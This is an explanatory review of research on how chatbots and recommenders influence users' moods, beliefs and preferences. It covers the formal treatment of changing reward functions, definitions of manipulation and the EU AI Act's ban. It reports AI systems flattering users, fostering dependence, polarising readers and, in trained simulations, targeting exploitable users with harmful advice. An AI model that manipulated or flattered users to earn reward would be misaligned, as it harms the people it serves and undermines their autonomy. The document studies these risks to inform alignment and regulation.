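Companion chatbots can improve people's mood for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session than before it. Loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, possibly because the daily check-ins seemed caring. On most days, however, people who had just used the chatbot were less lonely than the control group.

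Enjoyment and attachment can also move in opposite directions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the activity inside Meta's Llama 3.1 model to make versions that were more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, simulated emotions and showed interest in the user, while the colder ones were formal and distant.

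At first, participants found the warmer versions much more engaging, but most of this advantage disappeared over the month. Sadness at the end of conversations increased with all versions and was about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warmer ones. The warmer versions had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health. Among all participants, 23 percent became sadder about parting from the chatbot while enjoying it less, which Kirk and colleagues consider a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that a warm chatbot produces one more such case than a cold one for every 23 people who use it.

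Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied reliance on AI for advice. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Participants usually preferred to ask close friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one.

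Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 points compared with 5.70). They didn't spend less time with other people, feel more certain of their views than the neutral group, or become less intellectually humble. The differences in advice-seeking and satisfaction are between two kinds of chatbot, so they don't show how using a chatbot compares with using none.

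Google DeepMind researchers tested whether a chatbot's memory makes people more attached to it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had information from a survey the user had completed, and a third had neither. Users of all three versions felt closer to the chatbot over time, and memory did not significantly affect this increase. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory had mostly no effect.

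After the five days, people who had used the version of the chatbot with memory or the one without personal information were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before the trial. Every group used a chatbot, so some of this change may be due to spending a week thinking about difficult relationships.

Memory may matter more for what a chatbot learns about its users. In an exploratory analysis, Akbulut and colleagues found that the amount of personal information people revealed grew faster when the chatbot remembered them. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, chatbots used this kind of information to identify users who would reward harmful replies. Akbulut and colleagues didn't train their chatbot on users' ratings, so their trial couldn't show whether a chatbot would learn to do the same with real users.

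### Changes in what people want

Kirk and colleagues came closest to measuring a change in preferences. Before and after the four weeks, they asked participants how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in future. Adjusted for the first answer, the second was 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale for users of the warmer versions than for users of the colder ones (95 percent confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). In a separate trial with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later.

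The researchers assigned the versions at random, so this is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can affect how much people want such companionship. It is weaker evidence of a lasting preference, since participants gave their second answer just as they were losing access to the chatbot, and some may have been temporarily reluctant to part from it. It is also unclear from the study how much of the difference came from warm chatbots attracting people and how much from cold ones putting them off.

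In another trial, according to *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), Soh and colleagues had people do four days of career exercises, either with a GPT-4o agent or in a written journal. They ran the trial first with students and then with a larger online sample. Those who used the agent ended the programme less committed to their career plans. The design included a follow-up survey a month later, which could help show whether the change lasted. But losing commitment isn't necessarily harmful, because discussing a career plan may reveal good reasons to reconsider it.

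### Signs of influence in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examines how people use Claude in practice, whereas experiments assign people to chatbots they may not have chosen and topics they may not care about. Language models classified 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 by whether they could distort users' beliefs, or lead users to make value judgements that weren't really their own or act against their values.

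Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, usually because Claude validated something the user already believed. Less severe cases were more common, especially on personal topics. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

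In 0.048 percent of conversations, the researchers also found signs that users' beliefs had actually become distorted. Some of these users had adopted a conspiracy theory and acted on it. In a further 0.018 percent, users had acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because many people wouldn't notice the harm or return to mention it.

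The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, the category closest to preference tampering. Such cases would be very hard to detect from a single conversation, because the researchers didn't know what users had valued beforehand and couldn't follow them from one conversation to the next.

They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of harm. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs also scored above average, while those in which users had acted against their values scored well below average. This suggests users penalise harm they notice and reward some harm they don't. However, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who come for reassurance may give generous ratings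 anyway.

### What users' approval rewards

Most of these studies also recorded how much people liked the chatbot or wanted to keep using it:

| Study | Comparison | Effect on users | Users' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsing or disapproving chatbot | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends | Rated its replies 9% better and were 13% more inclined to return |
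| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Less satisfied with their social interactions | 54.6% of a separate group of 500 chose it over neutral and challenging ones |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold chatbot | More attached, no healthier | Rated it 11 points more engaging at first, 4 points by the twentieth session |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic or standard chatbot | Stayed closer to their initial leanings | Rated it less useful and less enjoyable |

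People often prefer the chatbot that serves them worse, but only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already flatter users about as much as users like. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. Kirk and colleagues found that participants preferred moderate warmth to extreme warmth. But among the 100 models they tested, released between 2023 and 2025, newer ones were more relationship-seeking, and the typical 2025 model was approaching the level that participants liked best.

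High ratings for a harmful reply don't by themselves show an influence incentive. A participant in Cheng and colleagues' experiment might rate the endorsing chatbot just as highly even if the conversation didn't make her surer of herself. The chatbot would have an incentive to make her surer if her greater certainty itself raised its reward, for example by making her more likely to return.

A chatbot could gain reward by making people want AI companionship, depending on how it was trained. If it were trained on ratings of each conversation, it would gain little, because people in Kirk and colleagues' study enjoyed the warm versions less as the month went on. It could gain more if its reward depended on how often people came back. This incentive is plausible, but Kirk and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on either reward, and nobody has shown a chatbot learning to act on the incentive with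 real users.

The reward that developers use therefore matters a great deal. *Who's in Charge?* describes human feedback as still central to the training that follows the initial stage, although developers also use artificial examples based on written principles. According to OpenAI's 2025 accounts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from the public helps train its models, and live tests of ratings and usage help it decide which version to release. These live tests are an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues studied, so they could favour a model that makes people keener to return.

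In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the failed update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should help with specification gaming, because it would penalise charm that wears off and advice that people come to regret. But a longer horizon could also reward a chatbot for gradually making people prefer its company to their friends', since those people could be satisfied users months later. OpenAI didn't explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction. Counting return visits would be especially risky, but a careful survey could also miss the problem, as the score for satisfied reading did in the invented example.

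## Whose preferences count when the AI can change them

OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction doesn't settle whether a chatbot that changes its users should be judged by the users as they were before or as they are afterwards. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues illustrate the problem with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging healthy habits, and Alice would end up truly satisfied.

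The paper introduces a mathematical model of such cases and uses it to compare eight rules for deciding which preferences an AI should serve. Every rule either leads to objectionable influence in some simple example or makes the AI so cautious that it often does nothing.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

An ordinary MDP has a single reward function. A dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) has a family of them, written R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state. This includes everything about her that affects how she rates the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the transition function covers both:

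T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Here, s is the state of the world and a is the AI's action. Each R_θ also rates actions the AI might take while the person is in a different cognitive state, so the model can represent someone who objects today to a future in which she happily accepts manipulation.

The main example concerns Bob. At each step, an AI either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or leaves him alone, which returns him to his natural state. His two selves rate these actions very differently:

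| Who rates the step | AI leaves Bob alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI's reward at each step is the rating Bob gives at that moment. The first conspiracy theory costs 100, because natural Bob rates it, and each later one earns 100:

| Number of steps | Total for always leaving Bob alone | Total for always showing him conspiracy theories |
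|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

With a horizon of three steps or more, the AI does best by converting Bob. But if natural Bob rated all three steps, conversion would score −300 and leaving him alone would score 30, while the conspiracy theorist would rate them 300 and −300. When no single policy in a DR-MDP is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have, somebody has to decide whose ratings count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call such a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous.

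Under one definition, an AI's policy influences a person if her reward functions develop differently from how they would if the AI did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences her. This definition is broader than the causal one used with influence diagrams because it includes side effects. For example, it covers a recommender that makes a user fonder of cats by showing her the cat posts she already likes.

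Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but she does once she is energised. If her ratings match Bob's, the two cases are mathematically identical. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob, and no rule that uses only the rewards and transitions can recommend both. A fuller description might distinguish the cases, but the researchers doubt that designers can capture everything relevant.

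### Eight ways to choose

Real-time reward is the rule under which the AI converts Bob. It adds up the ratings the person gives at each step, on the grounds that each moment should be judged by the preferences the person has at that moment. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning roughly follow this rule, since each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

Real-time reward can even favour a change that both selves reject. Suppose a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before the change, and rates them at 25 and 20 after it. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the changed self rates everything higher.

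A defender of the rule could reply that converting Bob improves his life if his numbers are right. This assumes that his two selves use the same scale and that it makes sense to add their ratings. The rule also gives each self a reason to exaggerate. Natural Bob could prevent his conversion by rating it at −1,000, but the conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own ratings.

Final reward uses the person's judgement at the end to rate every step. The argument for it is that people often understand an experience better once it is over. But it ignores all earlier objections, so an AI can increase its reward by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist in a single step. He then rates that step at 100, compared with 10 if the AI had left him alone. A chatbot trained on users' ratings of whole conversations has an objective close to this one.

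Two other rules are meant to score the AI by preferences it can't change. Initial reward scores every step by the person's preferences at the start. Natural-shift reward scores each step by the preferences she would have had by then if the AI had done nothing, which leaves room for her to mature. (The penalty based on a random feed relied on an estimate of these preferences.) But natural-shift reward can't help people improve on how they would have developed without the AI, and both rules can still lead an AI to change people.

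Constrained real-time reward adds up the person's ratings as they occur but considers only policies under which her preferences develop exactly as they would if the AI did nothing. This rules out influence on her preferences by definition, including the influence of a good teacher, and in most of the paper's examples inaction is the only policy left. Myopic reward counts only the present step, so the AI can't plan to change the person now for more reward later. It still allows any influence that increases reward immediately, and it makes the AI less capable.

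The privileged reward approach evaluates everything by one reward function that the designer considers correct, such as what a person would want if they were calm and fully informed. This is fine if the designer chooses well. But nobody can ask a fully informed version of that person what they want, and designers will disagree about the answer.

The last rule is Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD). It accepts a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the accepted policies, it picks one that the AI can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the undecided Taylor all consider indecision the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore lets the AI encourage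 either career.

Under ParetoUD, an AI would leave both Bob and Diana alone, because each has a self that objects to being changed. Kanwal and Tran argue that ParetoUD would often lead to inaction in practice. The problem could grow as AI systems become more capable, because a system that can change a person in more ways has to satisfy more possible selves, any of which can veto a policy.

### The reluctant poet

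Judging an AI by someone's initial preferences doesn't protect her from influence, even though the AI can't gain by changing the standard it is judged by. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show this with an example adapted from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their character, also called Derek, has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life.

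An assistant that maximises initial reward encourages Derek to become a poet and keeps encouraging him, because Derek, when he was ambitious, would have rated this highly. But Derek now rates each step at −10. His change in preferences is a side effect of giving him what he originally wanted, and it doesn't increase the reward the assistant maximises.

In another example, an assistant earns its reward by changing what someone wants. A man aims to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than his target. An assistant judged by his original target does best by making him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three, because then he drinks two. His situation improves from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but it is −5 by his new one because he is worried and still missing his target.

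Holding the judge fixed isn't enough here because the man's wants also determine how much he drinks. A path-specific objective that treated his wants as delicate would remove the incentive to change them, since it would calculate the reward from how much he would drink if his target stayed at two.

Initial reward can also trap people in the preferences they start with, which the researchers call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers, it will convert him again, regardless of what he now wants. Periodically relearning his preferences may not help, because a locked-in Bob will keep asking for the same material.

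The paper gives a milder example from a cooperative cooking game, in which a person and a robot make onion soup. The player comes to enjoy each task more by doing it. At first he cares only about the score and about delivering plates, and the robot optimises these initial preferences. While crossing the kitchen, he could easily drop an onion into a pot and improve the score. But this would move his preferences halfway towards onions, and he might then spend less time on plates, so the robot has an incentive to block him. With real-time reward, the robot might block the plates instead, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate, which gives a player who enjoys handling onions more to enjoy.

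### Long and short horizons

A longer horizon gives an AI more time to make up for any reward it loses while changing someone. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a theorem about this for real-time reward. It covers people with two possible reward functions, where a particular action moves them permanently from one to the other and every action has a certain outcome. If the AI can reach a higher average reward per step after the change than the best it can reach without it, then every optimal policy changes the person whenever the horizon is long enough.

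The theorem holds because the AI loses reward once, when it makes the change, but gains reward at every later step. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, since he recovers when the AI leaves him alone, but the arithmetic is similar. Compared with inaction, converting him loses 110 at the first step and gains 90 at each later one, so the AI has a net gain from the third step on. If it gained only 0.1 per step, a net gain would take more than 1,100 steps. The theorem doesn't establish how long the horizon must be in any real case, or whether a system would find the optimal policy.

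Clickbait, by contrast, becomes less attractive to a recommender as its horizon lengthens. It brings higher rewards at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A recommender with a horizon of one step chooses clickbait, whereas one with a longer horizon shows ordinary news until the final step. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also make it worthwhile to get users addicted, which takes longer.

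Some forms of influence are optimal only at intermediate horizons. The researchers construct a case in which influence yields a reward of -10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction yields 1 per step. Influence is optimal for horizons from 6 to 15 steps but not for shorter or longer ones. A developer who tested two horizons and found no incentive for influence at either could still create one by choosing a horizon between them.

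A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, which looks myopic, but it chose them by their predicted effect on how much longer the user would watch in that session. The researchers show that if a developer keeps retraining such predictions on the results, the system will, under ideal conditions, reach the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning.

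The table gives the best behaviour under each objective when Bob starts in his natural state and the horizon is long, except under myopic reward:

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News or clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
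| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait until the user is disillusioned |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen judge | Depends on the chosen judge | Depends on the chosen judge |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Initial and natural-shift rewards favour clickbait because the user whose judgement counts never becomes disillusioned. Apart from a well-chosen privileged reward, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid a bad result in all three cases, and they do it by choosing inaction each time. (In the clickbait example, ordinary news counts as inaction.)

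### Earlier, later and counterfactual selves

The best argument for respecting the earlier self is that the AI hasn't yet influenced it. People also choose to bind their later selves, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests, and as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. But a judgement isn't better just because it came first. Alice's later order for fast food could be a lapse, or it could be reasonable because her health has improved. An AI may also have influenced the earlier self already, since someone who starts using a new assistant may have spent years with an old one.

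The later self has experience that the earlier one lacked. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices, such as whether to have a child, change what people value in ways they can't assess beforehand. If so, only the person who has been through the change knows what it is like, and she has to live with it. In 2019, Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off.

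Bob the conspiracy theorist also has experience of his new life, and he approves of it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected in 2022 that manipulation can produce the judgement that is supposed to justify it. He proposed requiring that people endorse a nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this condition from single nudges to long sequences of actions, and also includes the preferences of selves that the person may never become.

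The preferences a user would have developed without the AI seem like a good standard, because they can mature and the AI can't tamper with them. But friends, advertisers and employers would still have shaped those preferences, and they aren't always a good guide. A therapy chatbot that served the wishes a client would have had without therapy would defeat much of the point of therapy. As people come to use AI for most of their daily tasks, it also becomes less clear what life without the AI would look like.

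Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a compromise for people making their own decisions, which is to take a weighted average of what their different selves value. We can apply this idea to Bob's three steps by giving natural Bob a weight of w and the conspiracy theorist the rest:

conversion: −300w + 300(1 − w) = 300 − 600w

leaving him alone: 30w − 300(1 − w) = 330w − 300

The method favors converting Bob unless natural Bob has more than about 65 percent of the weight, so equal weights would favor conversion. It makes the disagreement precise but doesn't settle it, because somebody still has to choose the weights. Carroll, Foote and colleagues add that choosing new weights at every step could produce inconsistent plans. A converted Bob would presumably give his new self more weight.

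### How the change comes about

Bob's case differs from Diana's in ways their ratings don't capture. Nora Ammann, in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), argues that people's values are malleable and that some changes to them are legitimate while others aren't. An AI should avoid causing illegitimate changes, but also avoid preventing legitimate ones. Ammann holds that legitimacy depends on how a change happens, not on whether the new values are good, much as an election can be legitimate whoever wins. She tentatively judges legitimacy by how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it.

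If Diana installed the trainer and can silence it whenever she likes, its nudges pass this test fairly well. Bob's case does worse, because he never asked for conspiracy theories. Many cases fall between these two, such as a user who freely chooses every video but never decides to become a different kind of viewer. Being able to stop protects people less once their preferences have changed. Bob could close the app at any time, but after his conversion he no longer wants to.

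In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes the kind of change that an AI should not prevent. Someone may take a classical music class because she senses value in the music that she can't yet hear. Her present tastes don't fully justify the effort, and she doesn't yet have the tastes that would. Callard's main claim is that people can acquire values rationally in this way, although Carroll, Foote and colleagues list her with Paul as denying that such choices have a rational basis. An AI that optimised for the student's initial preferences would play her the music she already enjoys.

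A change in preferences can also be suspect even if nobody deceives or pressures the person. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines adaptive preferences, which form when people stop wanting what they can't have, often without noticing why. The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. An AI could cause this by making some options harder to find, as in the example of the traffic system whose user came to prefer destinations that were easy to reach. Her contentment wouldn't show that the system had served her well. Still, giving up an impossible ambition can be sensible, so adaptation doesn't always mean that something has gone wrong.

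One way to avoid judging changes in preferences is to assume that people are only discovering what they wanted all along. An AI could then help them learn what they would prefer if they were fully informed, and serve those preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this a partial solution. It works for someone who orders an unfamiliar dish and finds she dislikes it, but not for someone whose informed preferences change through gradual drift, her own decision or a transformative experience.

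Developers also face a practical version of this problem when people answer the same question differently at different times. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines changes in people's moral judgements, argues that the right response depends on the cause. If people are gradually working out what they think, a system should give more weight to their recent answers. If the answers vary at random, it should use methods that tolerate noise. Neither method would help if an AI had illegitimately pushed the answers in one direction, and giving more weight to recent answers would make matters worse.

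### Limits on influence

If nobody can reliably tell legitimate preference changes from illegitimate ones, a developer could try to keep all changes small. Kanwal and Tran propose this as one of five constraints in what they call constructive alignment. The name refers to research suggesting that people construct their preferences through experience instead of consulting a fixed list. Kanwal and Tran therefore consider AI influence on preferences unavoidable and want to govern it.

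Their limit on influence sets a maximum distance from the baseline at any step, which is meant to control the speed of change, and a budget for all steps together, which is meant to control the total. The formulas don't quite do this, because an AI could move a person almost all the way to the maximum in a single step. To limit speed, the maximum would have to apply to the change in preferences between one step and the next.

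How much of the budget a shift uses depends on both its size and how long it lasts. With a budget of 10, a shift of 0.1 uses all of it after 100 steps, even if nothing changes after the first step. A shift of 1 that disappears after five steps uses only half. If the maximum allowed both shifts, the budget could therefore permit a large, brief shift while ruling out a small, lasting one.

Because the limit compares averages, a maximum that rules out an action certain to convert Bob could still allow one with a small chance of converting him.

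The other four constraints address some of what a limit on distance misses:

- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences don't grow, on average. This could separate Bob from Diana, since conspiracy theories are usually false and a nudge to exercise needn't mislead anyone. It wouldn't protect someone whose tastes change without any false belief.
- Reflective endorsement requires that the person doesn't regret the course of events when she looks back from the end. Like final reward, it could approve of Bob's conversion.
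- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. Kanwal and Tran hope that an AI would resolve such conflicts in favour of deeper commitments, but their measure counts only the amount of disagreement. An assistant could therefore satisfy it by making Alice care less about her health.
- Empowerment requires the AI to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants.

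A limit on influence could still be a useful safeguard, because it restricts the damage an AI can do when its designers have misjudged which changes are good. Kanwal and Tran only outline the idea, leaving open which baseline to use, how to measure distance from it, and how large the maximum and the budget should be. They suggest stricter requirements for systems that are persistent, personalised or highly influential. Letting users set their own limits would fit Ammann's emphasis on self-direction, but an AI that earned more reward under a looser limit would have an incentive to persuade users to relax it.

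## How manipulation is defined, tested for and banned

Regulators and AI developers have to act before there is agreement on which changes in people's preferences are legitimate. The EU has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI systems since February 2025, and Google DeepMind tests new models for manipulative ability. The ban covers influence that leads people into seriously harmful decisions, and the tests mainly measure how well a model persuades when someone instructs it to, so neither deals directly with preference tampering.

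### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger sort earlier definitions of manipulation by four criteria:

- Incentive: influencing the person would raise the reward the system receives in training.
- Intent: we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves its objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
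- Harm: the influence leaves her worse off.

Manipulation is hard to define because every criterion causes problems. Three invented examples illustrate this, each with a system that changes what someone wants. A maths tutor earns reward when a student's test results improve, and it picks exercises that make her fond of algebra, since students who enjoy a subject practise more. An advertiser's chatbot earns reward for sales, and it praises running shoes in ordinary conversations until a user who has never run wants a pair. A news recommender earns reward for clicks over a year, and one of its readers develops a taste for outrage.

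| | Tutor | Advertiser's chatbot | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes | Yes | Yes, given its long horizon |
| Intent | The designers wanted this effect | The advertiser wanted this effect | Unclear, as the designers only wanted clicks |
| Covertness | Low, if the student knows the aim | High, if the praise looks like ordinary advice | High |
| Harm | Probably none | Depends on whether she has a use for the shoes | Depends on whose preferences count |

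All three systems have an incentive to change people, so having one doesn't distinguish the tutor from the others. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a system for choosing maths exercises would be useless if it didn't act on its incentive to change students' beliefs. They therefore doubt proposals to count all intentional influence as manipulation. An incentive isn't necessary for manipulation either, since a language model can imitate manipulative passages in its training text without having any incentive to influence people.

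The advertiser's chatbot comes closest to meeting all four criteria. According to Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, users often fail to notice advertisements woven into a chatbot's replies. They measure the influence of an advertising intervention π on the chance that the system recommends or selects a product x as

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

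where u stands for the user's preferences, c for the context, and ∅ for no intervention. An auditor with access to the chatbot could estimate this by running the same conversations with and without the advertising. But the formula takes the user's preferences as given, so the auditor would also have to follow users over time to find out whether the chatbot had changed them. Qiu and Mei conclude that long-term shaping of preferences still lacks frameworks for detection, measurement or disclosure. They also accept that some commercial influence helps people, which is why the harm criterion remains open even here.

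### Intent in a trained system

The intent requirement is meant to separate systematic influence from accidents. A recommender that is still experimenting might happen to show a reader several outrage articles in a row and change her taste. The influence could be covert and harmful, and the system could be rewarded for it, but calling it manipulation seems too strict if the system never does it again.

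Henry Ashton has proposed a definition of intent based on criminal law. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulated news recommender had alternatives and benefited from polarising its readers. But it observed only their clicks, not their interests, so it couldn't observe when they became polarised. Its training method, Q-learning, also doesn't predict how an action will affect the reader. Read strictly, the definition implies that the recommender didn't intend to polarise anyone, although it did so systematically.

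Kenton and colleagues instead ask whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that this approach could help to measure intent. It resembles the counterfactual test used by Evans and Kasirzadeh, and their recommender would probably count as intending the polarisation under it. The two approaches therefore give different answers, even for a system simple enough that a researcher could print out everything it has learned.

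Larger systems are harder to judge. A language model's predictions about its user, if it makes any, are spread through a network that researchers can only partly interpret. The model may not separate beliefs from preferences as people do, so researchers might not recognize a plan to influence someone. Its written reasoning isn't a reliable guide either. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained mostly described their harmful advice as good for the user.

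*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests instead that a system can have an intention to manipulate based on its designer's intention, but concedes that this becomes complicated when the system acts autonomously. The approach works for the advertiser, who wanted people to want shoes, but not for engineers who asked only for clicks and got a system that changes what its readers want.

### What a person has to be unaware of

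Covertness is also hard to test. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed the influence, but people may be wrong about how a system works, and even its designers may not understand the strategy it has learned. The question itself can suggest the idea, because people tend to agree with what an interviewer implies. Carroll, Chan and colleagues consider measuring how well people understand the system instead, but few users could understand a modern recommender well enough.

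It is also unclear what the person must be unaware of for a system to count as covert. The outrage reader knows that an algorithm picks her articles. She may not know that it trains on clicks, and she almost certainly doesn't know that it has learned to accept fewer clicks now to get more later. Nearly every recommender is covert if ignorance of any of these facts is enough, but hardly any are if the person must be unaware that the algorithm exists.

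Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think it probably does. On their account, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) object in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that guilt trips are manipulative even when the target recognises them. This is a good counterexample because "coercion" doesn't fit well when a user sees that a companion chatbot is making her feel guilty about logging off and stays anyway, though she could have left.

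### The EU ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act prohibits placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it if all these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The objective or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
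- As a result, they make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can break the rule without aiming to distort anyone's behaviour, because having that effect is enough. The Act's preamble adds that nobody needs to have intended the harm. But the word "purposefully" still requires some purpose behind a manipulative technique, and it is unclear whether the word also applies to deceptive ones. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman propose interpreting the phrase through incentives, intent and covertness, which would exclude systems that manipulate people only incidentally. Courts would then face the difficulties of ascribing intent.

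The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission approved a draft of the guidelines on 4 February 2025. They explain how the Commission interprets Article 5 and are meant to make enforcement consistent across the EU. Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so a court could interpret the article differently.

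The ban fits some cases of specification gaming quite well. Suppose a company released the chatbot that told a chef recovering from a heroin overdose to take a small hit. The chatbot hid the danger, which impaired his ability to make an informed decision, and the likely harm is grave. It would be a weak defence for the company to say that it had only trained the chatbot on user ratings, though it could still dispute whether the word "purposefully" applied.

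### A feed that never deceives

The news recommender is a harder case for the law. Every article it shows could be accurate and clearly labelled, and after a year the reader could still come to prefer articles that provoke outrage over articles about cooking.

The reader can see every article, so nothing is subliminal, and no article deceives her. The only technique left is the selection of articles, which would have to be purposefully manipulative. A court would then have to decide whether a learned policy can have a purpose that its designers didn't share.

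Her ability to make an informed decision also seems intact. She knows what she is clicking on and is as well informed about it as she was a year ago. A lawyer might argue that compulsive use impairs her judgement, but that argument wouldn't cover an ordinary change of taste.

The third condition is probably met, since she now clicks on articles she would once have ignored. Proving it would mean comparing her with similar readers who used a different feed, and would usually require the platform's own data.

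Harm is easier to argue when a feed's small effects are counted together. *Manipulation and the AI Act* observes that a feed may only keep someone from doing the laundry on any one day, but can lead to years of mindless scrolling in total. The Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, so a feed isn't exempt just because it works slowly. Someone would still have to show that the harm is significant, and changing a person's tastes isn't harmful in itself.

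The ban therefore probably wouldn't cover the feed, mainly because it deceives nobody and leaves the reader able to make informed decisions. The advertiser's chatbot is more likely to be covered because it conceals its purpose, but buying unwanted running shoes would hardly count as significant harm. According to the preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising, also aren't manipulative in themselves.

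Matija Franklin, Ashton and colleagues had criticised drafts of the Act for neglecting preference change, and the final text addresses this criticism only in part. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered subliminal techniques used to distort behaviour, but only if they caused physical or psychological harm. The final version adds manipulative and deceptive techniques, and covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. But it still regulates behaviour and decisions, so a change in what someone wants matters only if a prohibited technique caused it and it leads to a harmful decision.

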